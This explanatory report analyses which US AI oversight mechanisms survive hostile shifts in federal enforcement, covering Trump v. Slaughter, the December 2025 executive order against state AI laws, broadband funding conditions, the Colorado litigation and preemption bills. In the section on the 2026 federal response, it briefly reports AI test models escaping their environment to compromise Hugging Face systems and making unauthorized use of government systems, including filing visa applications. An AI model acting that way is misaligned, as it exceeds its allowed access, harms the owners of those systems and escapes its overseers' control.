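# Which AI oversight mechanisms survive a hostile change in federal enforcement priorities

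## How federal enforcement of AI rules rises and falls

AI oversight in the United States consists of the laws, lawsuits, contracts and private arrangements that give companies a reason to test their AI systems, describe them honestly and remedy the harm they cause. Congress has not passed a general AI statute. Federal agencies instead apply older laws on consumer protection, job discrimination, lending and computer crime, and presidents add instructions through executive orders. State attorneys general (AGs), the states' chief legal officers, are usually elected and can sue companies on the public's behalf. Private plaintiffs, insurers, standards bodies and the government offices that buy AI products can also put pressure on companies.

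Federal enforcement rises and falls from one presidency to the next, and sometimes within one, while the statutes stay the same. So it matters which other mechanisms keep working when federal officials lose interest or turn against them. Durability here means how much a mechanism still changes company behaviour after federal priorities shift against it.

A "hostile" change in priorities means one that weakens enforcement, whatever the motive. Officials who want fewer AI rules have a serious argument that fifty state rulebooks cost more to follow than one national rule, and that heavy rules might lose the country its technical lead over China. Even if they hold that view in good faith, the effect may be that nobody checks compliance.

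### Who enforces what

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a five-seat agency for consumer protection and competition, has the widest reach over AI products. It enforces some 80 statutes, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The important one for AI bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company deceives its customers if, for example, it advertises a safeguard it doesn't have. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Neither test depends on the technology, so the law can apply to chatbots even though it was written long before they existed.

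The commission can write binding rules, hear cases in-house and sue in federal court. The sums involved can be large, and the justices cited a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon from September 2025.

Three other agencies cover narrower areas. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces laws against job discrimination, so it can act against an employer whose hiring software screens out applicants by race, sex, age or disability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees lenders. Federal credit law requires a lender to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down, and in 2022 the bureau took the position that using a complicated algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes, including computer break-ins, and represents the federal government in court, including when it sues states.

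Executive orders are a president's instructions to federal agencies, and they can impose duties on private companies only by using power that Congress has already granted. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest AI models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, without needing a vote in Congress. A later president could restore it just as quickly.

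### How priorities change while the law stays the same

A statute tells an agency what it may do but rarely forces it to bring any particular case. In *Slaughter*, the Court repeated a line from a 2023 decision that the executive branch may "decide how to prioritize and how aggressively to pursue legal actions". Lawyers call this enforcement discretion, and most apparent changes in federal AI policy are changes in how officials use it.

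Enforcement usually starts to change when an agency gets new leaders, who can drop pending cases or settle them for small sums. They can also withdraw guidance, the documents in which an agency explains how it reads the law. The EEOC took its AI guidance off its website in January 2025, and the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice that May. Withdrawing guidance leaves the statute in place, but a company's lawyers lose the clearest warning of what the agency would sue over. Leaders can also shrink the staff, as the CFPB's leaders tried to do in April 2025 when they sent layoff notices to most employees. Staff cuts probably have the longest effect, because a new chair can reissue guidance in a week, but an agency may need years to rebuild a team of investigators who understand machine-learning systems.

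The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, and a presidential term lasts four. The next administration can therefore bring a case over conduct that its predecessor did not pursue, at least if the conduct happened late enough in the term. Companies tend to take this risk seriously. So even an unenforced federal law keeps some force, though how much depends on whether a company's lawyers expect the next administration to enforce it.

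Federal hostility to AI oversight takes three forms, which do different damage. *Federal retreat* means that federal agencies stop bringing cases but leave other enforcers alone. State attorneys general then have more work but face no new opposition. *Federal obstruction* means that federal officials try to stop other enforcers by suing them, attaching conditions to federal funding, or claiming that federal law overrides state law. *Selective enforcement* means that officials use federal powers against some companies or viewpoints and not others. It is the hardest form to prove because every agency has to choose its targets, and a subpoena sent to settle a grudge can look the same as one that reflects a sensible priority.

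### Trump v. Slaughter

For ninety years the FTC had some protection against sudden swings in enforcement. Congress gave its five commissioners staggered seven-year terms, capped either party at three seats, and allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Presidents shaped the commission by picking the chair and filling vacancies, but they could not remove members for disagreeing with them.

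When Trump took office in January 2025, the commission had two Republicans and three Democrats. He named a new chair, and the outgoing one resigned, as is customary, leaving two members from each party. In March he fired both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct but wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's "priorities". Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which followed *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 Supreme Court decision that upheld commissioners' protection against removal without cause. The Supreme Court then suspended her reinstatement and took the case before the appeals court had ruled.

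On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against her, 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that Article II of the Constitution gives the whole executive power to a single president, who must rely on subordinates to execute the laws and can answer for them only if he can fire them. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and therefore not executive. Roberts answered that writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in the government's name are all ways of executing the law. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor* outright.

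The best argument for letting the president fire FTC commissioners at will is accountability, because voters know whom to blame for bad enforcement if one elected person controls it. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, thought the history was far from clear and called the decision "egregiously wrong" (quoted in Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the consequences, writing that the agencies' powers "have just been reassigned to the President" (quoted in Venable, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners*, 2026).

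For AI oversight, the people most affected may be the president's own appointees. A commissioner from the president's party who wants to pursue a company the White House favours now knows the president can fire them. The Supreme Court's ruling doesn't prove that he directs any given case, but few agency chairs will need instructions to follow his priorities. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* (2026) treats control of an agency's leadership as control of its enforcement priorities. In its client alert *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn expects more White House influence over consumer protection and more volatility from one presidency to the next. The prediction of volatility seems right, since the ruling helps a president who wants aggressive AI enforcement as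 much as one who wants none.

The effect extends well beyond the FTC. Trump had also fired Democratic members of the EEOC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is the exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court left a Fed governor in office and pointed to the central bank's distinct history.

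The Congressional Research Service lists several options for Congress. It could take powers back from the agencies, require a minimum number of members before a commission may act, or require a supermajority vote, so that at least one member of the minority party would have to agree. These measures would restrain a president who wanted to use an agency aggressively, but they would do little to stop one from reducing enforcement. The minimum-membership rule might even make that easier, because a commission with too few members to act cannot sue anybody, and a president can leave seats empty. Gorsuch also pointed out that a president would probably veto any bill that cut his new power.

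The decision does not touch state officials. Article II concerns the federal executive, and no president can dismiss a state AG.

### From revocation to subpoenas, January 2025 to October 2026

In the first year of his second term, Trump withdrew from federal AI oversight and then also moved to obstruct state oversight. Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, he signed his own, titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and federal AI policy came to focus mostly on clearing obstacles for developers. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

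Security concerns then began to push the administration toward more oversight. By May 2026 the White House had a draft order on advanced models, and officials had reportedly considered making government reviews mandatory before dropping the idea. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but declined, telling reporters that he disliked parts of it and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

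He signed a version on June 2. It lets developers of models with advanced hacking abilities voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. It states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which existing criminal statutes allow.

How voluntary this is in practice is debatable. A company that stays out risks no penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in a law-firm memo, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, that it could be at a disadvantage for government contracts and for early access to other companies' models. Officials could use this leverage evenly or to reward friends, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

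The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies the same summer. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The inquiry had already begun, according to Walker (2026) in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, though the incidents surely made it more important.

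On September 29, Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a self-policing accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", and the document mentions possibly turning its steps into law later, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is not legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News reports in *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. The next day, the FTC publicly confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called this the first major US regulatory action since reports of AI systems going rogue began to appear.

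In early October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and made the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, one of its leaders. The task force had a case almost immediately, when Anthropic told the government that its models had made unauthorized use of government and other systems. In one instance, a test model had filed 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The department processed none of them.

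The task force responded on October 9 that all AI companies must report such incidents at once and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed the whole statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement contains no penalty and cites no statute, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report. It also told companies to cooperate fully with "federal and state law enforcement authorities". That wording is in tension with the December order, because it suggests that officials do not want to keep the states out of AI altogether.

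On October 14, the FTC next sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence that an agency uses to decide whether to sue. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal judge to order compliance. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The commission wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. That combination looks like preparation for a deception case, in which investigators compare a company's promises with its records, although nobody outside the agency knows yet. The FTC also plans to compel top executives to testify and to send demands to other AI organizations.

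There is little evidence so far that this is selective enforcement. The two companies that received demands had both disclosed serious incidents, which is an ordinary reason to start with them, and the planned wider round would weaken the suspicion further. But selective enforcement remains possible, because Ferguson runs the investigation and helps lead a White House task force on the same companies, and since June the president has been able to remove him from the FTC at will. Walker also notes Ferguson's complaint that AI firms are frightening the public to win a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. Ferguson could believe that and still run a fair inquiry, but the companies under investigation may doubt that he will.

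Policy reversed within a year, but only in part. Of the autumn's measures, only the FTC's demands are legally binding, and they rest on old consumer-protection powers that the commission already had in January 2025. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force opened a 120-day window, running to mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on AI risks. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The change was in the attention of a few senior officials, which can shift again.

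### Four questions for every mechanism

Because federal attention to AI rules changes so much, it is useful to compare the oversight mechanisms that depend on it with those that don't. Four questions distinguish the two groups, and most of the legal terms in this area relate to one of these questions.

Oversight mechanisms differ in who decides to use them. The decision to bring an FTC case ultimately rests with someone the president can fire. A state attorney general decides for a state and answers to its voters. Private people can decide for themselves if a statute gives them a *private right of action*, the power to sue over a violation without waiting for an official. The environmental version is the *citizen suit*, in which a private person or group sues to enforce an environmental statute. Both kinds of plaintiff must still show *standing*, a concrete injury of their own, and federal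 courts are strictest about this. Standing is an obstacle in AI cases, where the harm may be a risk that has not yet materialized or a decision that the injured person never learns a machine made.

A mechanism's survival also depends on the law it rests on. Many state cases use a *UDAP law*, a state statute against unfair or deceptive acts and practices in trade that resembles the FTC's authority. State law is exposed to *preemption*, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Preemption is *express* when Congress writes it into a statute. Its effect depends largely on whether Congress has set a *federal floor*, which lets states be stricter, or a *federal ceiling*, which doesn't. Supporters of a single national AI rule generally want a ceiling, since a floor would leave companies with the patchwork of state rules they complain about. Under the *market participant exception*,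 a state generally escapes preemption when it acts as a buyer and not as a regulator.

An enforcer's funding affects how exposed it is to a change in federal priorities. An agency that depends on yearly appropriations can lose its staff without losing any of its powers. A state enforcement office that relies on federal grants is more exposed than one funded by state taxes or its own settlements. Private lawyers often work for a share of what they win, so they don't need public funding, but they also pass over cases with small damages, however bad the conduct. Insurers are funded by premiums and respond to their own losses.

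Finally, federal officials' power to stop the mechanism varies even within one kind of settlement. A *consent order* is a settlement in which a company accepts continuing duties under the supervision of an agency or a court. New agency leaders can loosen an order that the agency supervises, but they have to persuade a judge to loosen one that a court supervises. Officials can also weaken enforcement with a *safe harbor*, which is legal protection for a company that follows a named standard or practice. The task force may already be trying something similar. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a report on a software vendor's website, says the task force is urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report serious incidents. The source is weak, but the arrangement would be a familiar one in which the government learns about more incidents and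 gives up some of its power to punish them.

Federal officials can only obstruct enforcers outside the federal government. They can sue a state, attach conditions to its federal money, or argue in court that federal law overrides its rules. Each of these requires a judge or Congress to agree at some point.

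## How Washington can block state and private enforcement

A president cannot repeal a state's AI law but has five tools for opposing it, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest: political pressure on state lawmakers, conditions on federal money, lawsuits against states, agency claims of preemption, and an act of Congress. Political pressure requires no legal authority, while an act of Congress can end both state laws and private lawsuits. Trump's December 2025 executive order set the last four in motion, and White House staff pressured state lawmakers by phone.

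### Executive Order 14365

In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the administration repeats the argument about fifty rulebooks and adds that start-ups suffer most. It also argues that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might push developers to make models produce false results so that different groups fare equally, and that some states regulate companies beyond their own borders. The administration therefore adopts a policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directs officials to act against the most onerous state laws until Congress supplies one.

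The order left every state law in force. Its effect depended on what federal officials did next, and several of them missed their deadlines.

| Section | Instruction | Due | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The attorney general forms an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Attorney General Pam Bondi formed it on January 9 |
| 4 | The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Commerce missed the date, and no list has surfaced since |
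| 5(a) | Commerce denies listed states part of their federal broadband money | March 11 | Commerce missed the date and in September put off further guidance |
| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | The FCC's clock has not started |
| 7 | The FTC explains when its own statute overrides state AI laws | March 11 | The FTC published a proposal on July 1 but no final version |
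| 8 | White House advisers draft a recommendation to Congress | None | The White House published it on March 20 |

As of late April, the agencies had finished none of the three steps due on March 11, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The missing Commerce list matters most, because the broadband penalty applies only to listed states and the FCC does not have to act until the list is published. Commerce did not answer Axios' questions about the delay. One plausible reason is that a list would give every state on it something specific to challenge, and some of those states would have Republican governors. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still listed the year's main attempts to override state law as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement.

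In Section 8(b), the White House recommended that Congress not override lawful state rules on child safety, computing and data-center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reform), or a state's own purchase and use of AI. Officials could add other topics. These exemptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress. Section 3 has none, so the Justice Department could sue over a state child-safety law without breaching the order, though the suit would be unpopular.

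### Pressure on state lawmakers

Political pressure is Washington's fastest way to block state enforcement, since a state bill can die within days of a call from Washington. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, sponsored a 2026 bill on frontier AI, the most capable models. The administration sent a letter opposing it, and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Lawmakers in Tennessee and Missouri also reportedly weakened AI bills under pressure from Washington. Axios described such calls to Republican-led states as a "whack-a-mole" substitute for a federal policy.

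The method depends on legislators who want the president's goodwill. It had little effect in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers, days after Trump signed his order. It may also become less effective with Republicans. Fiefia defied the White House on AI and went on to unseat a sitting state senator, though voters choose state senators for many reasons.

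By June 2026, six months after Trump's order warned states against regulating AI, they were regulating it more, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). Their bills had become narrower, dealing with chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, or the prevention of catastrophes. Levy attributes the narrowing to governors who vetoed or derailed broader bills they thought too hard on the industry, rather than to the White House. Some of that resistance came from Democrats and began well before the order.

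Federal pressure also works much better on a bill than on an enacted law, because undoing a law takes another majority in the same legislature.

### Conditions on federal money

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021, gives states $42.45 billion to bring internet service to homes and businesses that lack it. In 2025 the Trump administration rewrote the bidding rules to favour cheaper projects, so about $21 billion was left over. Section 5(a) of the order tells the Commerce Department to withhold these "non-deployment" funds from states with onerous AI laws, as far as federal law allows.

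Federal law may not let Washington do much to block state enforcement through funding conditions. Congress can attach conditions to the money it gives states, but it must state them clearly and connect them to the purpose of the program (*South Dakota v. Dole*, 1987). Congress also may not threaten to withhold so much money that states have no real choice (*NFIB v. Sebelius*, 2012). Agencies have even less room because they can add only the conditions that Congress has authorized. In 2025 federal judges blocked the administration from tying transportation grants to states' help with immigration enforcement, partly because Congress had not authorized that condition.

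The broadband statute does not mention AI laws. To connect the two, the order directs the Commerce Department to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects. The connection is weak, because Colorado's requirements for hiring software do not affect how a fiber cable in a rural area works.

Congress had also considered almost the same idea and dropped it. A 2025 Senate proposal would have added $500 million to BEAD and required states that took the money to give up regulating AI for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, calculated in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the new money was 1.2 percent of the program, but the condition could have reached all $42.45 billion. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. A state that lost broadband money over its AI law would surely cite that vote prominently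 in its complaint.

These problems may explain why the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, has been slow to issue guidance on non-deployment funding. On March 6 it postponed the guidance, saying it needed time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In June its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee to expect guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In early September the agency assigned some of the money to places that still lacked service and said more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

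Another BEAD condition shows how well this method can work once a state has been offered the money. California's 2018 net neutrality law bars internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The administration offered the state about $1.4 billion for broadband construction on terms that would stop it from enforcing its internet rules for 14 years (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). Consumer advocates urged Governor Gavin Newsom to refuse.

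California accepted BEAD funding but said it still wanted to enforce its rules (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). NTIA did not change its position (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). The dispute will probably reach a judge only when California tries to enforce the law against a provider. Until then, providers can cite the state's signed acceptance of the funding.

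Section 5(b) of the order describes the same bargain for AI. It tells every agency to consider whether its discretionary grants could require states to sign binding agreements not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money. Such an agreement needs no court ruling or vote in Congress if the state signs and nobody sues. This approach fails against a state that can do without the money or is willing to litigate. It also doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing unless the state law depends on the attorney general to enforce it.

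### Suing the states

The Justice Department can sue a state directly, but it needs a legal ground, and conflict with the president's policy isn't one. The order suggests two grounds and leaves any others to the attorney general's judgment. The Institute for Law & AI reads this as permission to use any theory department lawyers can devise.

One suggested ground for blocking a state law is that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A law that treats local and outside companies alike now usually survives. The other ground is that existing federal regulations override the state law, but this requires a federal regulation on the subject, and the administration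 has focused on removing those.

At first the AI Litigation Task Force, which is separate from the Super Intelligence Force, brought no cases. Baker Botts (2026) attributed the delay partly to the executive order, which called for the Commerce Department to identify laws for the task force first. The Justice Department later acted in Colorado without Commerce's list, while also pursuing several states over their climate laws.

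Lawsuits by companies can also block some state enforcement, but courts expect companies to sue promptly. In 2026 Minnesota banned AI tools that create fake nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued five days before the law took effect. The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). The September 4 ruling did not address whether the law violates freedom of speech. xAI has appealed, and Minnesota can enforce the law in the meantime.

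### Colorado

Colorado is the best test so far of what this pressure achieves. Its AI Act, SB 24-205, was the first broad state law on AI in important decisions and the only state law that Trump's order named. It covered AI tools used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Developers, and the "deployers" who use their tools, had to disclose and report certain information and take steps to prevent discrimination, including unintended differences in outcome. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it.

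On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the court agreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg (2026). PPC Land (2026) called it the first time the federal government had directly joined litigation against a state AI law. The department needed a private plaintiff for this route because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the U.S. attorney general join an equal protection case of general public importance that someone else has already filed.

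The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause rather than the grounds the order suggested. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected that the law would require companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups, which the department regards as a demand to treat people differently by race or sex. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs.

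Colorado had reasonable answers to the first objection. Checking a tool for unequal results does not require anyone to favour a group, and federal employment law has recognized claims over unintentional disparities since 1971. The second objection was harder to answer, but legislators could have resolved it by deleting a sentence. Neither objection would apply to laws that require developers to publish safety plans or stop chatbots from posing as therapists, so even a federal victory would have threatened only part of state AI law.

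No judge had to rule on the dispute. After the department joined the lawsuit, xAI agreed to delay its request for an injunction until Weiser finished writing rules under the act. Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court decided that request, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The agreement protected only xAI and left the act in place for other companies.

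On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, a narrower replacement that focuses on notifying people affected by automated decisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that opposes federal preemption, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. Courts normally drop a challenge to a law that the legislature has replaced, so the equal protection theory will probably have to be tested against another state's law.

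Efforts to change the original act began before Trump's order, so its replacement is not clearly a federal win, even though it came five weeks after the lawsuit and three weeks after the government joined it. Polis, a Democrat, had wanted changes since 2024, when he signed the act with a letter urging legislators to revise it. They tried and failed in their regular session of 2025. In a special session that August, they postponed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Anyone who wanted a rewrite before the act took effect therefore had to finish it in the session that ended in May.

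A rewrite of some kind was therefore likely even without federal pressure. That pressure may have made the rewrite narrower or helped persuade reluctant legislators, who must have considered the threat of a long lawsuit, but there is no good evidence that it did more. The case is more useful for understanding states whose governors have doubts, because Polis was already partly open to changing the law. Federal lawyers would find it harder to move a state where the governor and the attorney general both wanted to keep the law.

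The FTC was still using the old act as its leading example on July 1, seven weeks after Colorado had replaced it.

### Agency claims of preemption

Federal law can override state law even without a clause that says so, which courts call implied preemption. It usually arises when the two laws conflict, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. A valid agency regulation can also preempt state law, but only on subjects that Congress has given to the agency.

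The long dispute over net neutrality shows how an agency can undermine its own attempt to block state rules. In 2015 the FCC, which regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies, adopted net neutrality rules by classifying broadband as a telecommunications service, a category over which Congress gave it strong powers. In 2017, with a Republican majority, the commission ended the rules by voting to put broadband back into a category over which it has little power. It also forbade states to adopt stricter rules.

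In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules but threw out its blanket ban on state rules. The judges reasoned that an agency cannot preempt state law in an area where it lacks the power to regulate, and the FCC had just said it lacked that power. They left open whether a particular state rule might conflict with federal law.

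Later cases mostly went the states' way. The Justice Department sued California over its net neutrality law on the day the governor signed it, but dropped the suit in 2021 after Biden took office. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused the industry's request to block the law, and in 2024 another appeals court upheld a New York law that makes providers offer cheap broadband to poor households. The Biden FCC brought back national net neutrality rules, but an appeals court struck them down in January 2025, ruling that the commission had no power to impose them. That ruling helped California's law, because it confirmed that the FCC had little authority to override a state.

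The grant condition on California's broadband money may achieve what a lawsuit and a federal order failed to, because the state agreed to the condition.

The FCC would be in a weaker legal position with AI. Section 6 of the order asks it to consider a national reporting standard that preempts conflicting state laws, but Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio, not over AI models. A court would ask whether the FCC had authority to set the standard before considering any conflict with state law.

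The FTC has authority over deceptive AI products. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC argues that users expect an AI system to pursue the goals they give it, so a state that makes a company bend the system's output toward the state's own goals is making the company deceive its users. A law like Colorado's would then be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (FTC, 2026).

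The preemption argument has several problems. A company that tells users how it adjusts its system no longer deceives them, so it can often obey both Section 5 and the state law. Many of the outputs at issue, such as hiring scores, are predictions rather than facts, so they have no truth to alter. Section 5 also has no preemption clause, and states have enforced their own deception laws alongside it for decades. The law firm Steptoe says the statement leaves open, among other questions, how far implied preemption reaches and how disclosures affect consumers' expectations.

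A policy statement also lacks the force of law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's assertion, in the introduction to a regulation, that its approval of drug labels blocked injured patients' lawsuits. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts decide for themselves what a statute means, so the FTC's opinion carries even less weight. EPIC told the FTC in July that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Some binding FTC rules might override conflicting state laws, but EPIC's objection holds for a policy statement.

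The statement could still obstruct state enforcement by changing what companies do. Under it, the FTC would use Section 5 against companies that steer their systems toward undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones (Arnold & Porter, 2026). A company that adjusts a hiring tool to satisfy a state might then worry about a federal investigation, and its lawyers would advise it to do as little as the state will accept. This could happen without a court approving the FTC's theory, and a state may struggle to challenge a nonbinding document. The effect is hypothetical so far because the statement is still a proposal.

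### An act of Congress

A federal statute would avoid nearly all of these difficulties. When Congress expressly overrides state law, judges mainly have to decide what the statute blocks, which may include private lawsuits as well as state regulations.

The federal pesticide statute is the standard example. It bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a jury verdict can count as such a requirement, but that states may still allow damages for conduct the federal statute prohibits.

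*Monsanto v. Durnell*, which the Court decided on June 25, 2026, concerned the same clause. A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell $1.25 million after finding that Monsanto should have warned users about the cancer risk of its weedkiller Roundup. The company argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had approved a label without the warning, so the verdict demanded something different from federal law. Durnell argued that the federal statute already bans labels that leave out necessary warnings. The Justice Department backed Monsanto, although in 2022, under Biden, it had told the Court that the clause did not block such suits. The decades-old clause thus gave a new administration a way to intervene against private plaintiffs without a new law or a case of its own.

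An AI statute could create the same opening, depending on its wording. The first serious bipartisan text of 2026 was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also have barred states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

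The draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years. Supporters could say that a pause gives Congress time to learn, and that states get their powers back if Congress does nothing more. But three years is a long time in AI, and state laws would have stayed blocked even if federal officials never enforced the duties that replaced them. The draft would clearly have blocked safety laws such as New York's. One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

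In July the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The bill would require developers to manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

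Its savings clauses, which list the state laws that survive, cover laws of general application, rules for the companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and state procurement. Someone who sues a developer for ordinary negligence would therefore have a good argument that the suit can go ahead, though the company would probably answer that a verdict amounts to a new obligation on developers. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on auditing AI companies, praised the narrower preemption in a statement that Capitol Releases published.

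In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws. On paper, the draft offers much more protection than the House bills, but it puts nearly all of that protection in federal hands. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can remove the leaders of most agencies that might use the power. A future administration that lost interest could approve every model, and the states could not make up for it.

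On November 19 Trahan revised her outline of the House bill to call for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would give way, according to Broadband Breakfast. A floor holds up much better when federal priorities change, because a state can keep enforcing its own stricter law whatever the federal agency does. But companies would still face different rules in different states, and somebody would have to decide whether a given state law is "more protective". That is harder when one law requires an audit and the other a public report than when both set different penalties for the same duty. If the bill gave the decision to a federal agency, officials could block stricter state laws one at a time by ruling that they are not more protective.

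### The patchwork argument and the states' reply

There are serious arguments for a ceiling. A developer releases one model to the whole country, so a single strict state can set the terms for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Differing deadlines, definitions and reports cost money without necessarily making anyone safer, and a start-up has fewer lawyers than Google to handle them. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want a uniform standard to prevent a patchwork, according to the announcement on Capitol Releases, so this concern is not limited to Republicans or just an excuse for doing nothing.

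States reply that there is no national standard to replace theirs. EPIC called the White House's March framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". State laws also vary less than one might expect from fifty states, since most have no law on frontier models and New York revised its safety law to resemble California's. States can also correct mistakes faster than Congress. Colorado's legislature rewrote its act before it took effect, but a flawed federal ceiling might last for decades.

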